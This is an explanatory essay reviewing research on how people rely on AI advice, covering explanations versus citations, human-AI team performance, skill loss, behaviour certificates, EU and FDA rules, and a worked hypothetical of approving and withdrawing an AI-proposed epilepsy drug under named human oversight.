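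In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected these earlier results and then ran experiments in which the program was only about as good as the people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw the program's answer and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was highlighting on the words or phrases that supported the answer.

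On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the program scored 84%. People who saw the program's answers and confidence scores reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the program's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, explanations instead raised people's accuracy on the program's mistakes by about five points, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

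Language models now explain almost everything they write, usually fluently. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented model called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The last column of this table averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

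| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which is why people agreed with wrong answers so often. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though people opened a source only about 28% of the time. Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil and then gave its population as 213 million out of 430 million. People were less likely to accept answers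 with such contradictions.

In a more recent experiment, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with a program that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. Some people also saw the program's separate conclusions from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the program more, even though it was set up to be right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict didn't change people's decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but apparently by making people follow the advice more in general, which helps when the advice is usually right.

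*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed a program's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive had less effect, possibly because people found them unconvincing.

Citations also did better than explanations in the experiments in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), where people judged a chatbot's statements about data. With citations, they tended to rate correct statements as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. This fits Kim's results, although the experiments measured ratings rather than decisions. People can compare an answer with a cited source, but a fluent explanation may only add more text from the same model, and that text may not describe how the model reached its answer.

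### People and programs together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3.

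The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one group of experiments, a program was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the program. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the program, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion. Across all the experiments, people working with AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were the better of the two, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

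If that explanation is right, people are worst at correcting machines that outperform them, which are also the machines whose results they are least likely to understand. Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference on average.

A program's higher score is not enough reason for a hospital to remove people. The hospital may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a doctor in charge, and then the useful comparison is between doctors using the program and doctors working alone. It also has to know beforehand whether the doctor or the program is better for its own patients, whereas the researchers could look at the scores afterwards.

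Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at generative AI, such as language models, and got similar results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though only a small part of the data allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so readers have to decide how far to rely on the agents' work.

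In this newer review, people's improvement over working alone was larger when the AI gave explanations. The explanations may only have led people to follow systems that outperformed them, as the smarter screen did with the doctor. The studies also differed in other ways, and the researchers treat the finding as exploratory.

### Doctors and biologists

Bansal's and Kim's participants were people recruited online. The evidence is mixed on whether specialists are better at judging advice in their own field. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The experts gave more weight to a wrong AI estimate when it matched the error they had already made. If the true figure is 40%, for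 example, an expert who guessed 55% may take an AI estimate of 60% as confirmation, which is much the same mistake as the people who judged car prices made.

Another study followed radiologists in three hospital departments who received AI recommendations without reasons. Radiologists in one department were able to use the recommendations because they investigated them and compared them with their own readings, which took a lot of effort on top of a full day's work. Those in the other two departments didn't investigate the recommendations or use them in their final decisions.

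Hugie and colleagues did their own study of spatial biologists, who examine where different cells sit within a tissue. Ten of them spent about an hour analysing their own data with Claude Science, an Anthropic system that writes and runs analysis code. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, how much different kinds of information had increased their trust. Plain-language explanations averaged 3.90, the code 3.62, and a second AI model's checks for errors 3.11.

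Ten biologists are too few to establish a ranking, and only eight of them rated the code. Nine rated the automated checks, though only seven reported having seen them. The study also didn't measure whether any of this information helped the biologists find errors, so the ratings show only what reassured them.

Their behaviour may be more informative. All ten said that an explanation and code wouldn't be enough for them to trust a result without a picture. One suspected a mistake, compared the output with the original image, and found that the system was right. Another noticed unusually large cells and attributed them to the type of tissue, but the system had chosen an unsuitable method for outlining cells. This biologist later named large cells as a reason to question a result, so knowing the warning sign hadn't been enough to make them act on it.

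Checking also took time. One participant needed 24 minutes after the first failed attempt to get a usable view of the images. Hugie and colleagues mention research by Vasconcelos and others in which explanations did reduce over-reliance when checking was worth the effort. Buçinca and others found that designs that made people think harder about the advice also reduced over-reliance, but people liked the most effective designs least.

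### Whether interpretable systems do better in practice

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an accurate program may still do less for patients than a less accurate one that doctors can interpret. They cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to keep rejecting a program's advice even after they have seen it do well. This is more common when people are experts, have seen the program make a mistake, or find it opaque. Doctors who get 80 of 100 cases right on their own would still get only 80 right if they ignored an opaque program that was right in 95, but would get 90 right if they always followed an interpretable program that was right in 90. A blanket preference for accuracy could therefore lead to avoidable deaths too, which is the objection London raised to a preference for simplicity.

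London objected to simpler models only where there was no firm assurance that other benefits would make up for the lost accuracy. A trial in which patients did better with the interpretable program would provide that assurance, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to assume before anyone has run such a trial. The Swedish breast-screening trial can't settle the disagreement, because it didn't include an interpretable program for comparison.

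The experiments on explanations only partly support Hatherley's side. Explanations make people accept more advice, which could overcome algorithm aversion, but they often make people accept wrong advice too. If a program is much better than the doctors, the benefit may outweigh the harm. But the explanation would then work by persuasion, and a hospital might get the same benefit by persuading its doctors to follow an opaque program.

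Hatherley and colleagues could reply that these experiments mostly tested explanations added to opaque systems. A user of an entirely simple model, such as Rudin's list of rules about re-arrest, can check the inputs against the record, much as people could check Theta's answers against its sources. How often being able to check would make up for lower accuracy depends on the task.

### Feedback and confidence scores

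People may have judged advice badly in these experiments because they had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told the right answers. Only ten of the papers included any such feedback.

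When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, but this figure comes from only 24 results and is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. None of the studies compared people with and without feedback on the same task, so other differences between the studies might explain the result. Still, it makes sense that people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out which answers were wrong.

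In Bansal's experiment, participants learned the right answer after every review. With the program's help, they did better than either the program or people working alone. They did just as well when the program gave no explanations, so the explanations may not have been what helped them.

In that experiment, the program was right more often when its confidence was higher. Of its eight mistakes on 50 beer reviews, seven were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. A person who followed the program on the other 25 would get 24 right. If she judged the low-confidence reviews herself and was right about 82% of them, as people were overall, she would get another 20 or 21 and score about 89%. The participants averaged the same score, though this doesn't prove that they used this strategy. The experiment also doesn't show how much the confidence scores helped, because everyone who saw the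 program's answers saw its confidence too.

Other ways of showing uncertainty have been less successful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person experiment that tested a standing warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at telling when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on it badly.

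Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, so radiologists who screen for cancer may learn less from feedback than weather forecasters do.

### Losing the ability to disagree

Someone who relies on a program for years may lose the skill she needs to correct it. Suppose the doctor with the X-rays gets out of practice and would now be right about only 70 on her own. If her mistakes are independent of the program's, she would disagree with it 34 times instead of 26, and be right in only 7 of those disagreements instead of 8. She could still catch most of the program's errors in principle, but she would have to pick them out from many more disagreements in which she was wrong.

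Her hospital might not notice, because if she always follows the program, the joint score stays at 90 while her own score falls from 80 to 70. The loss would show only if the program failed or someone tested her without it.

Doctors who had used AI for a few months found fewer bowel growths when they worked without it, which may be an early example of skill loss. Vaccaro and colleagues say their newer review can't show how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills, and a single session of 30 cases can't show this either.

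### Explanations or track records

These experiments are evidence against relying on an explanation alone to decide whether to accept an output. People too often agree with an output because it comes with an explanation. Explanations seem more useful when they point to something people can check for themselves, such as a source, an original image or a contradiction.

A good track record is a better guide to whether to follow a program in general. Where the program was clearly better than the people, they would usually have scored higher by following it every time. But the doctor can't tell from a record of 90 right answers in 100 which ten X-rays the program got wrong. To judge that, she needs information about the individual case, and the hospital has to test whether that information separates right answers from wrong ones.

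The experiments provide much less evidence about the other reasons people want explanations. In Bansal's, Kim's and Mishra's experiments, the researchers chose the cases and fixed the system's accuracy. No participant had to work out whether a program that did well in one hospital would fail in another, or defend a decision to the person it affected.

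## What responsible use requires when no one understands the result

Even if a hospital's doctors judge a program's advice well, somebody still has to decide whether to use the program, and for which patients. People who think we should stop demanding explanations say we should instead work out when a system deserves trust. That advice helps a hospital, laboratory or regulator only if it leads to conditions they can check. The arguments so far suggest five such conditions.

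| Condition | What an outsider could ask to see | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A stated range of use | A list of the cases the system is for, and those it isn't for | Computational reliabilism |
| Independent evidence of performance in that range | Test results from people with no stake in the answer | Computational reliabilism, and Ortmann's reply to Koskinen |
| Monitoring for change | Recent results, and the figure that would trigger a review | Computational reliabilism, and the case for understanding as a way to catch failures |
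| A way to stop or reverse | A fallback that staff have actually practised | The view that human understanding cannot be given up |
| A named person who answers for the decision | Someone with the time, information and power to refuse | The view that machines cannot be trusted as people are |

None of these conditions requires anyone to explain the result. Researchers who try to translate machine findings can still help people meet them, because a partial explanation may show where a system's range should end or what its users should monitor. Schwartz's forecast gives people a reason to want such conditions but doesn't include any.

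### Behaviour certificates

The biotechnology company Genentech was the source of a detailed proposal about evidence. There, Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argued that people should study how a model behaves instead of how it works. They should begin with a "trust contract", which states what the model has to do, on what kind of data, and what counts as success. They then collect behaviour certificates, each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about the model's behaviour. The model's trustworthiness is

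P(the model fulfils the contract | the certificates),

or how likely someone should think it, given the certificates, that the model will do the job.

Suppose a hospital requires a network to find at least 90% of the tumours in scans from its own scanner. Staff test it on old scans containing 60 tumours, and it finds 57. It would be careless to conclude that the network finds 95% of tumours, because with so few cases the true rate could be as low as about 86%, which is below the 90% the hospital requires. It would be worse to draw any conclusion about another hospital from this test. Shen says early medical models often led people to make that mistake.

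Shen would grade each certificate from 1 to 5 on whether its conclusion follows from the evidence, how relevant it is to the contract and how easily people can understand it. A mathematical proof about a model might get 5 for the first but 1 or 2 for the others, while a test on data held back from training might get 4 for all three. This would expose some bad arguments. But Shen gives no rule for combining the grades into a probability, so two careful people could read the same certificates and disagree about whether to use the model.

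Some certificates come from a model's design. If engineers build a network so that the order of its inputs can't affect its output, that guarantee holds even for data nobody has tried. This is one of the few kinds of evidence that remain valid after a distribution shift, though it usually covers only a small part of what a contract requires.

Users also need to know when a certificate no longer applies. Shen mentions Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed when its pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. Whatever evidence there was for trusting the autopilot didn't cover a flight with a faulty altimeter.

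### How much access people need

Shen also describes increasing levels of access to a model. A job applicant is at level 0 if a program rejects her without her knowing it exists. She is at level 1 if she knows about the program and has seen a few examples of its inputs and outputs. At level 2 she can run it as often as she likes on any applications she chooses, and at level 3 she can also see how it reaches its decisions.

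Level 3 is what people usually mean by interpretability, and Shen argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Someone at level 2 can do without it by running the model on the cases in the contract and counting its mistakes. Level 3 isn't sufficient because reading a complicated system doesn't reliably show what it will do. Programmers test their software even when they have written every line, and doctors don't accept a drug just because the theory behind it sounds right.

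The argument about sufficiency is convincing for complicated models. Shen's further claim, that level 2 access is necessary, is too strong as the paper's title puts it, and the paper itself allows that inside knowledge can be enough when the model and the contract are simple. Anyone who reads Rudin's list of rules can see that it predicts another arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, without running it once. (To find out whether those predictions come true, they would still need data about people.)

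The claim that level 2 is enough also depends on having the right cases to test. A doctor may be able to run a network a million times in an afternoon, but she can't yet check its five-year forecasts or try it on a disease that hasn't appeared. Shen accepts that gathering the evidence may take enormous effort, but in some cases no amount of effort would produce it in time.

Looking inside a model is most useful for finding faults. Shen's example is a network that recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in the picture. Once researchers knew this, they could predict, without a large new set of photographs, that it would go wrong on sauce without a spoon and on spoons without sauce. One bad reason can show where a network fails, although finding dozens of sensible ones wouldn't show that it works. A hospital should therefore probably accept level 3 access if it can get it, even if it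 doesn't insist on having it.

Certificates also give no information about the people who control a model. Shen compares this to nuclear weapons, where a government may be confident that another country's missiles work and still worry about how that country will use them. A company could earn excellent certificates for one version of a program and then quietly sell another.

### Results that people have checked but can't explain

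Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for findings that are verified but not understood. The labelling rule is that researchers who report a result found by AI should state whether any human can explain why it holds. The dependence rule is that anyone who later relies on an unexplained result should say so. Suppose one team reports an unexplained link between a protein and a disease, a second bases a blood test on it, and a third recommends the test to hospitals. Without the dependence rule, doctors reading the third team's paper might never learn that the recommendation depends on a link nobody can explain.

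Under the third rule, explaining a known result counts as research in its own right, which funders should pay for and universities should credit. Since nobody can explain everything, the last rule is that researchers should start with results whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect what people decide to pursue.

These rules are fairly easy to enforce, because colleagues can question anyone who claims to understand a result. But the label "verified" could cover both a drug tested on 200 people and one tested on 20,000, so readers would also need something like Shen's certificates.

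The rules cover treatments that have already passed their trials, but the urgent-need track lets researchers put off understanding while they are still looking for a treatment.

### Four points at which a person decides

Software can confirm that a check came out correctly but not that it matches the claim, which is the problem mathematicians face with Lean. Eigner and colleagues therefore want people to decide at four points:

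1. Before any checks run, a person states the claims and what would count as success.
2. After the checks, a person reviews how the system interpreted anything ambiguous.
3. After an audit comparing each check with its claim, a person decides what to do about every mismatch. The choices are to try again, accept the result with a label, openly change the claim, or stop.
4. At the end, a person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms doubtful entries in a record of who decided what.

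They tried the checking stage on the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The system detected that "0.37" could be exact or rounded, and it tested both readings. One of its three tools couldn't settle either reading. The other two refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, but only the person who made the claim could say which she meant.

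This is a sensible way to save people's time for questions that software can't answer, but so far it is a design with a small demonstration. Eigner's group didn't run the audit on their example, and they haven't measured how many mismatches the method finds or how much work it saves. In their version, the same AI also writes the checks for every tool, so it could misread a claim the same way three times and produce a record that shows no problems.

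### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education and policing, and systems that are part of products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 13 requires the makers of a high-risk system to give its users enough information to interpret its output, including the system's accuracy and where it may fail. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's capacities and limits, override its output and stop it.

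Neither article binds anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in July 2026, gave companies more time. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a standards committee time to set out how companies can comply. (Some other transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but these are about telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.)

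Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. If they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed a different chapter, but the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it isn't clear what anyone can demand before then.

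Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may give people less explanation than they expect. An employer could perhaps comply by telling an applicant that a program's score and a gap in her work history counted against her, without saying why the program scored her as it did. And because the article covers only the uses listed in the Act, a patient whose tumour a diagnostic device missed may not be able to invoke it.

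The Act therefore requires performance as well as an understanding of a system's limits and its part in a decision. It doesn't require anyone to know why a high-dimensional result holds. The Omnibus also relaxed a general duty on staff training. Organisations used to have to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support their staff in learning about it, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge.

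Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it normally requires controlled trials showing that the drug works. The maker doesn't have to know how the drug works, but if nobody knows, the label has to say so.

The FDA issued draft guidance on AI in January 2025. Its purpose is to assess "the credibility of an AI model output" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025) for a specific context of use, with more scrutiny where the risk is higher. Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the process has seven steps, beginning with the question the model is supposed to answer. Sterne Kessler's *FDA Issues Draft Guidances for AI Use in Medical Devices* lists opacity and performance drift among the difficulties the guidance addresses. So the FDA treats opacity as a risk to manage, not as a reason to reject a model's output. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*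 still described the guidance as a draft as of June 2026. The guidance covers AI that supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it probably wouldn't apply to a program that only suggested a molecule.

### A drug nobody can explain

Suppose an AI system proposes a drug for adults whose epilepsy hasn't responded to other drugs. The drug prevents seizures in animals, but no chemist can explain how. The system's past successes are a reason to test this drug before others. Those successes hardly matter once the trial is over, because the trial tests the drug itself.

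The company first states that the drug is for adults aged 18 to 65 who have healthy livers and aren't pregnant. Doctors with no stake in the drug then run a trial with patients from that group. They give 1,000 patients the tablet and another 1,000 an older drug, and count the treatment as successful if a patient's seizures fall by at least half over six months.

An AI system analyses the data and reports that the tablet worked for 450 of 900 patients, or 50%. An audit finds that it left out 100 people who had stopped taking the tablet because it made them dizzy. Eigner's group want a person to settle this kind of mismatch. The statistician responsible for the analysis had said beforehand that anyone who stopped would count as a failure, so she has it redone. The corrected figure is 45%, still well above the 25% for the older drug.

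The regulator approves the tablet. Its label includes the range of use and a statement that nobody knows how the drug works. Under the dependence rule, anyone who designs a similar drug based on this one would have to disclose that gap too. None of the 1,000 patients in the trial had liver failure, but a trial of that size can't rule out a rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. The company therefore agrees to track everyone who takes the tablet, and to suspend sales if liver failures exceed a set number. It names a safety officer who can order the suspension without the sales department's approval.

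Two years later, 40,000 people have taken the tablet and 12 have had liver failure, where doctors would have expected two. That is about one extra case in 4,000 patients. There was a 78% chance that a harm this rare would not appear among the 1,000 people who took the tablet in the trial, so nobody was careless to miss it. The number of cases is above the agreed limit, so the safety officer suspends sales.

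Stopping an epilepsy drug still takes some planning, because people who quit suddenly can have worse seizures. Doctors have to reduce the dose over several weeks while moving patients to an older drug, which they can do only if someone still makes it. Suspending the drug protects future patients but doesn't help the 12 whose livers have already failed.

Doctors look for a feature that the 12 patients share but find none, so the company withdraws the tablet for good. Meeting all five conditions kept the damage fairly small, but thousands of people lose a drug that was working for them. If anyone had understood how it harmed the liver, doctors might have been able to test patients for the risk and keep treating the rest.

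### A treatment that spreads

Suppose that, instead of a tablet, the AI proposes a mild virus that delivers the same treatment and spreads from person to person like a cold.

An ordinary trial is no longer possible, because the virus used as the treatment would spread to the comparison group. Researchers could isolate a few volunteers, but they wouldn't learn what the virus does after it has passed through millions of people and mutated. The independent evidence would have to come from animals, cells and computer models. A stated range of use would be meaningless, since the virus would infect everyone, including children, pregnant women and people with damaged livers, and they couldn't refuse it.

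Doctors could still count liver failures after the virus was released, but they would soon have no untreated people to compare with, and no one could stop the virus whatever they found. A named person could refuse to release it. If she approved the release and it went wrong, she could explain herself and resign, but she couldn't recall the virus.

The urgent-need track wouldn't help either, because it doesn't supply the missing evidence that the treatment is safe. A democratic vote might make the release more legitimate in one country, but the virus would also reach countries where nobody had voted.

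Understanding matters much more here than it did for the tablet. American regulators apply a similar principle when human trials are ruled out. Under a 2002 rule, the FDA can approve treatments for threats such as anthrax and nerve gas on the basis of animal studies, because nobody may poison volunteers to test them. But the FDA requires scientists to have a reasonable understanding of how the poison does its harm and how the treatment prevents it.

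Even a plausible theory wouldn't justify releasing the virus, since the theory could be wrong, as the one about vitamins and cancer was. It would be better to look for a version that can't spread, which researchers could then test like any other drug.

### Whether the named person is just a rubber stamp

Critics can object that the named person will soon approve whatever the machine produces. If a hospital asks a doctor to sign off 200 outputs in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, even if she takes no breaks. If she couldn't judge the outputs even with more time, her signature only gives others someone to blame when one is wrong.

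The pressure is likely to get worse. Mo calculates that the gap between what AI agents produce and what people can check could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 in five years, if the length of tasks agents can do keeps doubling every four to seven months and people check no faster. The figure is very rough, since longer tasks don't necessarily produce that many more results to check. But even a small fraction of that growth would overwhelm the doctor. Other AI systems could do the checking, but it's unclear who would check those systems.

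Mo proposes checking results in tiers. Software would scan every result for simple errors, and people would examine a random sample and anything suspicious. People would also fully review the most important claims. Eigner's group similarly suggests that people review the cases where tools disagree or a claim is ambiguous. This saves a lot of time, but a mistake that every tool shares won't look suspicious.

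Heidari and Mohseni reply that the named person must have real authority to reject a proposal and must be able to give reasons for accepting it. A hospital could check whether she uses this authority by slipping 20 known errors into every 1,000 outputs. If she approves 18 of the errors, the hospital knows that her oversight isn't working, and it can give her fewer cases or stop counting her as a safeguard.

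It would also help to ask people for decisions they are able to make. The safety officer in the epilepsy example never approved individual tablets and couldn't have explained how the drug worked. She was responsible for a few decisions, such as how many liver failures would be too many, and she had the time and evidence to make them. In this way, people can take responsibility for using something they don't understand, much as an airline's chief engineer can ground a fleet without knowing why a part keeps cracking.

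None of this works if the named person would lose her job for refusing. An employer can formally give someone the power to stop a profitable system while making it plain that she must never use it. The objection is valid for such arrangements, and when they fail, whoever set them up deserves most of the blame.
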